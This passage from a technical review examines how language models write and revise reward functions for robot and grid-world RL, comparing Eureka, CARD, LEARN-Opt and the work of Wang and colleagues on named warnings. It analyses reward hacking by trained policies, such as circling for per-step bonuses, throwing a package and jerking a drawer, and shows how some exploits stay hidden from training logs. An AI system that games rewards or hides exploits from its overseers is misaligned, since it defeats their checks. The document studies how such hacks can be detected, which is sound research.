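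Sun and colleagues also removed each type of feedback in turn on three Meta-World tasks: unlocking a door, opening a drawer and pressing a handle from the side. They report that CARD did best with all three types and that removing one could cause a significant drop in performance. The version without process feedback is their closest match to Eureka's ablation, but it removes the success rate and the return over time along with the component totals, and it leaves component values in the trajectory feedback. A drop therefore can't be attributed to the component statistics. Each curve averages five random seeds, which appear to repeat the training but not the writing of the reward function. If so, one good or bad edit by GPT-4 could account for a whole curve.

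In their worked example, the door-unlocking task, the training statistics did not help. After reading process and trajectory feedback, GPT-4 removed an unused orientation term and filled in a rotation term, which it labeled a placeholder in a code comment. The success rate didn't change. After preference feedback, it dropped the rotation term and added a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, and the success rate rose sharply. This is only one example, and GPT-4 had also had another round to revise the reward, so the preference feedback may not explain the improvement. But extra rounds don't always help, since a third revision made performance considerably worse on two of the easier tasks.

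### LEARN-Opt: letting the language model write F

Both Eureka and CARD need someone to define success. Cardenoso and Caarls object that Eureka therefore "cannot autonomously define what 'good' performance is", and that for some tasks a good $F$ is as hard to write as a good reward function. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a plain-English description of the robot and the task, without source code or $F$.

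In LEARN-Opt, a language model writes eight reward functions from the description, and the system trains a policy on each. The language model also decides what good behaviour would look like and how to measure it, then writes one program that calculates the measure and another that ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt repeats this evaluation step to produce three independent judges, which vote on the winner of every round. The language model receives the winner's code and its values on these measures and writes eight variations, for five rounds. Cardenoso and Caarls describe no list of component values in this feedback, so LEARN-Opt resembles the ablated Eureka with an $F$ written by the language model.

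They compared the two systems on five tasks, running each ten times with GPT-4.1 nano, and judged both with measures they wrote themselves. Eureka had an advantage because it used those measures throughout its search. The table gives results for policies trained with four new random seeds. The last column shows a version of LEARN-Opt that uses the researchers' measures instead of its own.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka: best run (mean) | LEARN-Opt: best run (mean) | LEARN-Opt with given measures: best run (mean) |
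|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 (5.02) | 3.40 (5.59) | 3.38 (6.88) |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 (0.54) | 0.39 (0.75) | 0.37 (0.46) |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 7.82 (5.55) | 8.07 (5.30) | 7.49 (7.01) |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 5.90 (3.99) | 5.42 (4.46) | 5.14 (4.53) |
| Drawer, share of steps with it open | 0.36 | 0.26 (0.07) | 0.52 (0.15) | 0.54 (0.16) |

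In the best of ten runs, LEARN-Opt did better on three tasks and Eureka on two, though Cardenoso and Caarls consider most of the differences too small to tell the systems apart. By mean score, Eureka did better on three tasks, and both systems did worse than the original hand-written reward on every task. Eureka's published results were much better, beating human rewards on 83% of tasks, but they used a larger model, twice as many candidates per round and a different version of the simulator.

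Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run such a system many times and keep the best result. This advice is harder to follow with LEARN-Opt, because they identified the best of the ten runs with their own measures, which a LEARN-Opt user is assumed to lack. That user would have to rely on the system's judges to choose among the ten, and the published figures don't show how well that would work.

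The last column bears more directly on component statistics. LEARN-Opt with given measures and Eureka both optimise an $F$ supplied by a person, but only Eureka lists component values. This version of LEARN-Opt had a better average result on four of the five tasks. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the result does not show that component values do harm. LEARN-Opt uses a prepared description of the robot instead of source code, repairs faulty code, and keeps the whole conversation in context. Cardenoso and Caarls say that Eureka failed on the drawer task because the source code gave the language model too little information about the goal. The comparison does suggest that such differences can matter as much as the component values, at least for a small model.

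LEARN-Opt doesn't remove the gap between $F$ and the designer's intention either. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, a language model will probably propose speed as the measure, as the benchmark's designers did. The three judges might disagree about how to calculate speed, but nothing in their instructions would lead them to consider gait if the description didn't mention it.

### Newer models

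A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that repeats Eureka's ablation with a newer model. The computation required may be one reason, since each version of Eureka in the original comparison involved up to 3,600 training runs (400 for each of the nine tasks) before the final evaluations.

Researchers still use the method with current models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a version of Eureka built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a baseline, with component statistics in the feedback. This baseline writes only four reward functions, in two rounds of two, and the paper includes no version without the statistics.

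Other recent ablations change something other than the component statistics. Liu and colleagues removed MLREF's written analysis of each round but still gave the language model the raw training results. Gao and colleagues varied how RF-Agent searches its tree, which kinds of edit it asks for and how it reasons about them.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran the broadest test, switching 30 design choices on and off in Eureka, RDA and CARD across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped: summarising the feedback, scoring candidates by task success, showing the language model four turns of history, and keeping the checkpoint at which a policy scored highest on its own reward. The benefit of summarised feedback suggests that presentation matters, but it doesn't show whether the component values are worth including. Most of the other choices had small or inconsistent effects, including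 several that had looked good in the papers that introduced them. A 28.6% loss measured with GPT-4 in 2023 may therefore not be the same size today.

With a stronger model, the figure could move either way. The model might need the log less because it could spot a badly scaled term by reading the code. It might also get more out of the log, since GPT-4 sometimes misread its own edits. Some narrower experiments bear on this. One tests ICPL, a system in which people choose between videos, without its record of reward values. Others compare training statistics with feedback from video. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* compares prompts that contain only the metrics with prompts that also name the fault.

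## Faults caught, and false alarms raised, when the numbers become named warnings

Eureka's prompt gives the language model lists of numbers and three general rules for reading them. An ordinary program could do some of that reading by checking the numbers against fixed thresholds and adding a named warning when something looks wrong. Youting Wang, Yuan Tang and colleagues tested this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, mostly in grid worlds and not on robots. Prompts that named the faults gave far better results than prompts with bare numbers. But much of the gain seems to have come from a list of common mistakes that was the same regardless of what happened in training.

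### Two numbers and one candidate

Nine of the 13 tasks come from MiniGrid, where the policy steers a figure around a small board. The figure can turn, move forward, pick up an object and open a door, and it sees only nearby squares. The other four tasks use simulated bodies: two arms that reach for a target, a runner and a one-legged hopper.

Most of the evidence comes from two of the grid tasks. In DoorKey-8×8, the figure must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square on an eight-by-eight board. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up an object behind a locked door, and the instruction contains no clue to where the key is, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Key Corridor*. Both tasks give a reward only on success. With that reward alone, policies trained for 3,000 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time in DoorKey-8×8 and 11.7% of the time in KeyCorridor. The language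 model is meant to add rewards for progress along the way.

Most of the experiments use Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Haiku writes one reward function, and the system trains a policy on it in a probe run, which lasts only 500 attempts and serves only to collect diagnostics. A program then calculates the success rate and the mean reward (the total shaped reward per attempt, averaged over attempts). If the success rate is below 95%, Haiku receives its own code, the two numbers and any warnings, and writes a revision. After at most three revisions, the system trains a policy from scratch for 3,000 attempts.

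This feedback is much less detailed than Eureka's, with no component values and no record of how the numbers changed during the run. The loop also doesn't select the best version. The last reward function Haiku writes goes into full training without its own probe run, even if the previous version was better, so a misleading warning can directly damage the final result.

The full loop reached 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 58.3% for Haiku's first reward functions, which were written under a shorter prompt. On KeyCorridor, it reached 86.7%, compared with 31.2%. These figures are averages over ten random seeds, measured on the last 100 training attempts. Other tasks gained little or nothing. In LavaGap, where the agent must avoid lava, policies did better with no added reward (64.4%) than after refinement (54.4%). In a task that requires moving a ball before unlocking a door, every method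 stayed below 1%.

Correcting a reward function can't improve results much if they depend mainly on luck in training. DoorKey-8×8 is therefore especially well suited to feedback on the code. Wang and colleagues trained policies on five reward functions, using five seeds for each, and the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance in success (95% interval 66% to 100%). For the hopper, it accounted for only 7% (95% interval 0% to 63%).

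### Three faults, but no rule for one of them

Wang and colleagues identified two common faults and one rarer one in the functions that Haiku wrote under the basic prompt. In reward flooding, small rewards repeated at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. With a misread interface, the code misuses the simulator, for example by treating action 0 as a compass direction when it means "turn left", or by reading a data field that doesn't exist. In weak shaping, the added rewards are too small to guide the policy towards the goal.

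The program checks three rules after each probe run:

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Plateau | Over 1,000 attempts, success between 10% and 70%, and improvement of less than 5 points |

The plateau rule cannot fire in these experiments because the probe runs last only 500 attempts. That leaves one working rule for flooding and one for weak shaping.

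No rule checks for a misread interface, and two summary numbers would be a poor way to find one, because code that rewards the wrong action may produce high reward or almost none, depending on how easy that action is. Better documentation helped more. When Wang and colleagues gave the models a complete description of the simulator's actions and data fields, every accepted function passed an automatic check for invented fields and invalid action numbers. These more obvious errors disappeared without any training, though the check can't detect valid numbers used for the wrong purpose.

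The researchers assigned the fault types themselves. A language model also labelled the functions independently, and when it chose flooding or a misread interface, it agreed with the researchers in 32 of 34 cases. Its accuracy across all categories, including weak shaping, was 71.4%. Weak shaping is hard to identify because a function with small bonuses can look the same as a learning algorithm that has failed.

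### What a policy earns by walking in circles

One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The policy learned to walk in circles, which produced a high total reward, but it succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. The environment's rules are enough to work out why circling scored highly.

According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, another documentation page, the figure earns nothing for failing and the following for reaching the goal:

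$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}$$

The thesis *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a limit of 640 steps for the 8×8 board and shows a direct solution that takes 18 steps and earns 0.9747. The agent uses two of those steps to pick up the key and open the door, so at most 16 can earn the forward bonus, worth 0.32 in total. Finishing quickly therefore earns at most 1.29, excluding any separate bonuses for the key and the door.

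Turning uses up a step, so a figure that walks around a block of four squares alternates between moving and turning. It moves forward on 320 of its 640 steps and earns a reward of 6.40, about five times what it would earn by finishing. If the code rewards choosing the forward action whether or not the figure moves, a figure that pushes against a wall for the whole attempt earns 12.80.

These totals overstate the temptation, because the learning algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99. The difference is large over hundreds of steps:

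| Behaviour | Plain total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task in 18 steps | At most 1.29 | At most 1.12 |
| Circling a block of four squares | 6.40 | 1.00 |
| Circling the edge of a 3×3 block | 8.54 | 1.34 |
| Choosing "forward" at every step | 12.80 | 2.00 |

With the discount, a perfect solution earns slightly more than the tightest circle but less than a wider one. A policy that has just started training hasn't found the perfect solution, and its random moves hardly ever lead through the door to the goal, but it can earn the forward bonus straight away.

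The reward for finishing also shrinks as the attempt goes on. Suppose that after 300 steps the figure faces the goal from four squares away. From that point, walking to the goal is worth about 0.63, while going round the tightest circle until time runs out is worth about 0.97. So the policy can do better by turning away from the goal, even under the discounted sum.

The rule flags this case because the mean reward of 6.40 is far above 0.5 and the success rate of 5% is far below 20%. In a per-step average like Eureka's, the forward bonus would appear as only 0.01.

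Wang and colleagues contrast flooding with potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, for how promising it is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$b(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of $n$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the terms in between cancel. The total depends on where the figure starts and ends, not its route, so the figure gains nothing by going in circles. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged.

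A bonus that the code gives only once, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, acts like a rise in potential that can't happen twice. The match is approximate, partly because the language model doesn't apply the discount in the formula, but it explains why one-time bonuses are the usual fix for flooding.

One published run on DoorKey-8×8 shows a repair of this kind. Haiku's first function gave one-time rewards of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, plus 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key. The probe run ended with 29% success. Haiku then removed the per-step reward and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67%. Larger one-time bonuses and more rewards for exploration brought it to 78%. Haiku's last revision removed the exploration rewards and added a penalty for staying still too long, and full training with that function reached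 99%.

None of the three warnings should have fired during this run. The reward-hacking rule requires success below 20%, and the lowest rate listed is 29%. Haiku seems to have removed the flood without being told about it, though the revision prompt did contain a standing reminder not to add per-step bonuses.

### Warnings, a fixed list, or bare numbers

That reminder is part of a list of common mistakes, which appears in every revision prompt regardless of the results. The other items are a note on what MiniGrid's action numbers mean and advice that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small. To separate the effect of the list from that of the warnings, Wang and colleagues compared three prompts. All of them included the success rate and the mean reward. The full version added the list and any warnings the rules triggered, another added only the list, and the metrics-only version just asked for an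 improved function.

| Feedback | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Metrics and list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Metrics only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

Each figure averages about ten seeds. Since the seeds varied a great deal, the gaps matter more together with their 95% intervals:

| Comparison | DoorKey-8×8: gap in points | KeyCorridor: gap in points |
|---|---|---|
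| Full version over metrics only | 29.0 (7.9 to 53.5) | 75.2 (56.0 to 90.7) |
| List over metrics only | 19.0 (−10.6 to 47.9) | 59.2 (32.1 to 83.5) |
| Full version over list | 10.0 (−1.8 to 30.3) | 16.0 (−13.6 to 46.7) |

The full version clearly beat bare metrics on KeyCorridor. It also beat them on DoorKey-8×8, but the evidence was weaker, with a p-value of 0.043 before correcting for multiple comparisons. On a third task, in which the agent unlocks a door and picks up a box, the success rate was 24.3% with the full version and 6.8% with bare metrics, and the interval for the difference also excludes zero. The list alone clearly beat bare metrics only on KeyCorridor. The evidence for the warnings is inconclusive on both KeyCorridor and DoorKey-8×8.

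On DoorKey-8×8, the full version scores 10.0 points higher than the list, but 9.9 of those points come from one of the ten seeds, on which the list reached 1% and the full version 100%. Perhaps a warning fixed a case that the list couldn't, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but an unlucky revision could explain the difference just as well.

Bare numbers did little to help on KeyCorridor. The average success rate of 11.5% is about the same as the 11.7% that policies reached with no added reward. A low success rate shows that the reward function is bad, but Haiku could already infer that from the request to improve it, and a single total for the reward doesn't show which line of code to change.

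The KeyCorridor figures need some caution, because the full system fell short of its original 86.7% in smaller reruns. In five sets of three to five seeds, with the same default settings, its average ranged from 35% to 71%. Even 35% is well above 11.5%, so its advantage over bare metrics is probably real. The 16-point gap between the warnings and the list is too small to interpret when the same system can vary this much.

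### How a sound reward function sets off the alarm

High reward with low success can mean that a policy is only partway through learning the task. In the published run, one of Haiku's revisions raised the one-time bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 each. Suppose a policy trained on a function like that always gets the key and opens the door but hasn't yet found the goal. It collects 1.0 per attempt and never succeeds. The program would warn of reward hacking, although the policy has learned two of the three stages and may only need more training. A language model acting on the warning might then remove the bonuses that got the policy that far.

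To look for such effects, Wang and colleagues removed one rule at a time and reran the system with three seeds:

| Version | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 93% | 71% |
| Without the reward-hacking rule | 95% | 100% |
| Without the weak-shaping rule | 64% | 100% |
| Without the plateau rule | 97% | 18% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward-hacking rule raises false alarms on KeyCorridor, which lead Haiku to spoil good reward functions. The bottom row makes this hard to accept on these numbers alone. The plateau rule can't fire in a run of 500 attempts, so removing it didn't change the system, yet success on KeyCorridor fell by 53 points. They attribute that drop to variation between reruns. The same variation could easily produce a rise from 71% to 100%, or the apparent benefit of the weak-shaping rule on DoorKey-8×8.

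If false alarms are doing harm, raising the cutoff for mean reward should help, because it makes the reward-hacking warning rarer. On KeyCorridor, average success instead fell from 74% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 53% at 0.5 and 48% at 1.0. On DoorKey-8×8, it rose from 80% to 94% and then 99%. Each average comes from at most five seeds, and the standard deviation was 40 points or more at every KeyCorridor setting. Varying the limit on the success rate between 10% and 30% gave no consistent pattern either.

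Wang and colleagues varied the threshold of the plateau rule. The change again had no effect on the system, yet results on KeyCorridor ranged from 53% to 100%, so the experiments can't identify a good cutoff. The innocent explanation makes false alarms likely in principle, but the grid-world results don't show how often they happened or how much harm they did.

The length of the probe run should also matter. In a sparse task, a policy may not have found the goal after 300 attempts, in which case its low success reflects unfinished training. Wang and colleagues tried 300, 500 and 800 attempts, with three seeds each. Success averaged 49%, 40% and 100% on KeyCorridor, and 67%, 100% and 98% on DoorKey-8×8. They recommend longer probe runs for hard tasks. This is sensible in general, but a set of KeyCorridor reruns at the usual length also reached 100%.

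### Running and hopping, where every warning was false

The cause of the false alarms on the simulated runner and hopper is certain. The standard reward function rewards forward movement at every step, and the benchmark does not define success for these tasks, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every policy. Mean rewards for whole attempts were around 2,000, so every probe run met the condition for the reward-hacking warning. The repeated warnings led Haiku to remove useful parts of the reward function.

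Wang and colleagues switched off the success-based rules for these tasks. In their place, the program compared the two halves of the probe run and warned if the mean return had fallen by more than 10% or changed by less than 5%. This stopped the false warnings, but the policies didn't clearly improve:

| Version | Runner: mean return | Hopper: mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 1,864 | 453 |
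| Haiku's first function | 2,190 | 485 |
| Refinement with false warnings | 2,040 | 525 |
| Refinement with corrected warnings | 2,215 | 472 |

The corrected version used six seeds and the others ten, and the differences in score are small compared with the variation between seeds. For the hopper, the version with false warnings has the higher average. The warnings were wrong every time and, as far as Wang and colleagues could tell from reading the code, made it worse, but they didn't clearly lower the scores.

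More training helped the hopper far more than any change to its reward. Wang and colleagues trained it with the standard reward for 1,600 attempts, the same total as the refinement loop, and the mean return was 882. The loop uses 600 of its 1,600 attempts for probe runs and discards the resulting policies.

The two reaching tasks are closer to the robot arms in earlier sections, and they do have a success criterion, which is that the end of the arm must come within 0.05 of the target. For an arm with two joints, refinement reached a success rate of 73.7%, slightly lower than the 77.0% of Haiku's first functions. For an arm with seven joints, it reached 12.8%, compared with 7.5% for the first functions. Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement over the unshaped reward for the seven-jointed arm, but the arm still missed the target in most attempts.

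### Giving the advice before the first attempt

If much of the benefit comes from a fixed list, putting that list in the first prompt could prevent the faults. Wang and colleagues tested this with a fuller prompt that documents the interface and gives three pieces of advice: reward each milestone only once, follow the documented actions, and keep the added rewards noticeable but smaller than the reward for success. They then compared each model's first function with a refined version of the same function. The models were Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

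| Model and task | First function | After refinement | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
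| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

Each row uses ten seeds, and both versions share the prompt, the first function and the training seed. This is the fairest test of the loop because the model has the general advice in both versions. None of the six changes remained significant after correction for six comparisons.

Opus 5 on KeyCorridor comes closest, and its interval excludes zero. Refinement improved the result on four seeds and left the other six unchanged. The significance test calculates how often an average change this large would arise if the direction of each change were random. Four changes can go up or down in 16 combinations, and all four agree in only two of them. The p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, and correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.75. With six seeds unchanged, the test couldn't have reached the usual threshold of 0.05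 even without the correction.

Five of the six averages in the table went up with refinement, and a larger experiment might confirm some of the gains. But the improvement over a well-informed first attempt is much smaller than the original comparison suggested. Haiku's first functions averaged 58.3% on DoorKey-8×8 with the short prompt and 79.2% with the fuller one, although these figures come from separate experiments. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost nothing left to gain on that task.

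### Four candidates and no warnings

A system could also handle bad reward functions by writing several and keeping the best. Wang and colleagues first gave each of three independent functions a probe run, then ran full training on the best one. This averaged 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Both figures are below the original refinement loop's averages, but neither difference is statistically clear.

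They then built a small Eureka-style search. Haiku writes two functions with the fuller prompt, and the system tests both and keeps the better one. Haiku revises that function twice from the bare metrics, without warnings, and the best of the four goes into full training. The search uses four requests to the language model and, with probe runs shortened to 375 attempts, 4,500 attempts in total, the same as the maximum for the refinement loop.

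This search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings. Neither difference is clear enough to show that one method is better. The result suggests that, for the same budget, selecting by success rate can make up for the missing warnings. The result is also consistent with the warnings helping a little and the lack of selection in the refinement loop hurting about as much.

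### What is left for the statistics

These experiments don't contradict Eureka's ablation, in which component statistics raised the average score, because Wang and colleagues never gave Haiku any component values. Their metrics-only prompt gave less information than even the ablated Eureka, which still listed $F$ at a series of checkpoints. For the function that rewarded every step forward, a breakdown by component would have shown that the forward bonus supplied most of the reward. Haiku might then have found the fault without a list or a warning, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

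It is also unknown how much the two numbers help on their own, since every revision prompt contained them. Testing a prompt with the fixed list but no numbers would show whether Haiku was responding to the results or just rereading its code with the common mistakes in mind. In the published run, Haiku removed a flood that the rules should have missed, which fits the second explanation.

The list also covers faults that Wang and colleagues had already found in this kind of task, and one item is specific to MiniGrid's action numbers. It wouldn't have this advantage on an unfamiliar robot. For known faults, written advice takes less compute than a training run and works before the first attempt. Training statistics are more likely to be needed for faults that depend on the particular body or learning algorithm, such as a badly chosen temperature.

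The reward-hacking rule relies on the success rate to check the reward, and the four-candidate search also relied on it to choose a winner. Neither use helps against an exploit that raises both the success rate and the reward.

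## Exploits that leave the statistics looking healthy

Reward flooding is visible in the training statistics because the mean reward is high while the success rate stays low. Other exploits raise both. In one task used by Lee and colleagues, a humanoid was supposed to push a package to a target. A policy trained on one of Eureka's reward functions threw the package there instead, and the task still counted as solved. Even a careful reader can't detect an exploit from the log if the log would have looked the same without it.

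### Same text, same revision

Let $T(\pi)$ be the feedback text for a policy $\pi$, meaning the lists of component values, $F$ and episode lengths. Let $c$ be the current reward code, and let $x$ be the rest of the prompt, such as the task description. The reward-writing model produces a revision $c'$ with probability

$$P(c' \mid x, c, T(\pi))$$

Suppose two policies are trained with the same reward code. Policy $\pi_1$ does what the designer intended, $\pi_2$ uses an exploit, and $T(\pi_1) = T(\pi_2)$. The language model then receives the same prompt in both cases, so every possible revision has the same probability in both. Two requests may still return different code, but only because the model samples its output at random.

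Suppose an edit to the reward function would stop an exploit but needlessly slow down a policy that behaves as intended. If the exploit and the intended behaviour produce the same statistics, a model that sees only those statistics will make the edit equally often in both cases, for example 30% of the time. A stronger model might have a different rate, but it would still be the same in both cases.

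Real logs rarely match exactly because training involves chance, but a weaker version of the argument applies when the two behaviours can produce some of the same logs. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between their distributions of logs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no log could come from both behaviours. The probability of any given edit differs between the two cases by at most $d$.

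The argument limits what the model can learn from the log, but the model can sometimes foresee an exploit by reading the code. For instance, a drawer term that depends only on the drawer's position clearly gives the same reward whatever moved the drawer. The task description may also rule an exploit out. In either case, the model can add a safeguard, though it would do so whether or not the exploit had occurred. If the code or the description suggests a quantity that differs between the two behaviours, the model can also add a component that measures it, so that the next log distinguishes them.

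A language model may also see a difference and still fail to fix the problem. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes the control program for a humanoid directly, without a reward function. On one task, the robot's arms often swept into the sides of a box. The model noticed that the box was being pushed off, but it didn't trace this to the way the arms approached, so its revisions never addressed the cause.

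### Two ways to open a drawer

The numbers in this example are invented. The reward function has a hand component, $e^{-5d}$, where $d$ is the hand's distance from the handle, and a drawer component, the drawer's position divided by 0.40 metres. As before, $F$ is 1 if the drawer ends up beyond 0.39. Every attempt lasts 100 steps.

Under both policies, the hand approaches the handle during the first 40 steps, when the hand component averages 0.40, and then stays there, which keeps the component at 1.00. One policy grips the handle and pulls the drawer out steadily from step 41 to step 80. The other hooks a finger behind the handle, waits, and jerks the drawer open between steps 59 and 62, slamming it into its stop.

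| Quantity | Steady pull | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Hand component, mean per step | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Drawer component, mean per step | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Success rate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Episode length | 100 | 100 |
| Speed of the moving drawer | 0.6 m/s | 6 m/s |

The speeds assume 60 steps per second and don't appear in the log. The drawer component has the same mean in both cases because both movements are centred on the same moment. In the steady pull, the drawer averages half open over 40 steps and is fully open for 20, which adds up to 40 (0.5 × 40 + 20). In the jerk, it averages half open over 4 steps and is fully open for 38, which also adds up to 40 (0.5 × 4 + 38). If the two policies also improved at the same pace during training, their logs would match at every checkpoint.

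The plain sum of rewards is also the same, so the reward function does practically nothing to steer learning toward the gentle movement, even though the drawer hits its stop with a hundred times as much kinetic energy in the faster one.

Adding the drawer's speed as a component wouldn't distinguish the two policies, because mean speed is distance divided by time, which is 0.24 m/s for both. Mean squared speed would distinguish them, at 0.14 for the steady pull and 1.44 for the jerk. So even if a language model adds a component to check for rough handling, the component could fail to show it.

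Other kinds of feedback text miss different problems. CARD, for example, prints values from individual attempts, so its feedback would show the drawer a quarter open at step 50 in one case and still shut in the other.

### What the averages leave out

**A policy can succeed in a way the instruction rules out.** In a published example from Lee and colleagues' own system, RDA, a humanoid had to push a package to a target, partly by placing both hands on it. The policy leaned its torso against the package instead. Its success rate was 1.0, but its alignment rate, a vision-language model's rating of how closely the videos matched the instruction, was only 0.30. The training statistics hinted at the problem only because the reward function had a component for hand contact, whose value was just 0.14 and 0.25 at the two moments the published analysis mentions.

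**A policy can pass the success test without doing the task.** The "leg-lift jump" in the ICPL experiments nearly does this, because a humanoid can get high enough off the ground to pass a minimal test of jumping without jumping as a person would. Eureka's object-passing task has a related gap because its $F$ ignores orientation, though the flat rotation values revealed this neglect.

Newer systems also let a language model write the success test. In *SEES* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes tests that both supply the reward and decide when a task is complete. *SEES* compares these tests with the benchmark's official ones on 900 recorded attempts at 18 tasks, and all four measures of agreement were between 95.9 and 98.2. This is good evidence that the model can reproduce an official test, but weaker evidence about exploits, because an official test can have the same gap as the generated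 one. The attempts also came from a ready-made policy that hadn't been trained on the generated tests, so it had no opportunity to learn to exploit their weaknesses.

**Rare harmful attempts can disappear in an average.** Suppose a reward function subtracts 1 for every step on which the arm hits someone. If attempts last 300 steps and one attempt in 200 includes a single such step, the mean penalty is about 0.00002 per step, which the log prints as 0.00. The printed maximum and minimum don't reveal the hits either, because they also come from averages across the simulated robots. The model may even remove the penalty after reading the log, because Eureka's rule about flat components would apply to it.

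A limited search found no documented case of this kind for rewards written by a language model. That is only weak evidence that such cases are uncommon, since a study that reports averages would miss them too. The nearest case comes from the food-and-water experiment by Booth and colleagues, in which many hand-written reward functions worked in easy layouts but failed in hard ones. Each time a participant trained an agent, the simulator placed the food and water in new corners and kept them there throughout training. Most failures occurred when the two were in opposite corners, as they were in four of the 12 possible placements. A participant who trained only three agents, the required minimum, had about a 30% chance of never seeing this arrangement. The experiment differs from the kind of case discussed here because its failures were common and their only harm was that the simulated agent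 went hungry.

**A policy can cause side effects that no component measures.** The simulated care robot that pressed dangerously hard on a patient's arm is probably the most serious example. *CriticHack* (2026) shows a similar problem in a more controlled comparison, again with a drawer. It trained policies on Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's behaviour from images. All five runs raised the success rate, but also the rate of failures in which the robot arm went for the wrong object. Five runs with the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success at least as much and left the rate of wrong-object failures unchanged.

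Success and wrong-object failures can rise together because other failures, such as never opening anything, become less common. Someone who saw only the success rate would conclude that training on Robometer had simply worked. The task, layout and learning algorithm were the same in both sets of runs, so the reward caused the difference. Robometer is a trained model, not reward code written by a language model, so the result doesn't show how often such code has this effect.

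A policy may also exploit an error in the simulator's physics and look healthy by every measure taken in simulation, because the fault appears only on a real robot.

### A gait that worked only in the simulator

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) adapted Eureka to write rewards for real robots. One task was to make a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run forward at 2 metres per second. They ran the search with two versions of the task description. One asked only for the speed, and the other added what they call a safety instruction. This instruction said that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, and it asked for a torso height of about 0.34 metres, an upright body, smooth leg movements, and joints that stay away from their limits.

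| Task description | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Without it | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The policy from the plain description was faster in simulation, but it made the robot drag its hip and three of its feet along the ground. On the real track, the robot fell face-first at the starting line.

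GPT-4's two final reward functions explain why the log could look healthy. The plain description led to

$$R_{\text{plain}} = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,|a_t - a_{t-1}| - 0.25\,\|\omega\|$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $\omega$ is the body's angular velocity. Nothing in this formula depends on how high the torso is or which parts of the robot touch the ground. Between two gaits with the same speed and smoothness, neither the components nor $F$, which depends only on speed, would show which one dragged a hip.

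The description with the safety instruction led to a product:

$$R_{\text{safe}} = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5g} \cdot L \cdot e^{-0.1|a_t - a_{t-1}|}$$

Here $h$ is the torso height, $g$ measures how far the body is from upright, and $L$ is 0 if any joint passes its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, one bad value lowers the whole reward. A torso 10 centimetres too low would reduce it by 39%, even at a perfect speed.

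Neither policy in the comparison was trained with domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties in simulation so that a policy can cope with differences in the real world. Its absence therefore can't explain why one walked and the other fell. However, the comparison used only one final reward function for each description, so the margins of error include variation between training runs and trials, but not between the rewards the language model might have written.

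The safety instruction is also more specific than its name suggests. Most of it describes how the robot should hold its body, and GPT-4 turned nearly every item into a reward term. The task description led GPT-4 to avoid the exploit, so this example doesn't show that GPT-4 would have found the dragging hip by itself. The instruction also covers only faults that its writers could anticipate. For example, the human-written reward for this task penalises collisions and motor torque, but neither machine-written function does.

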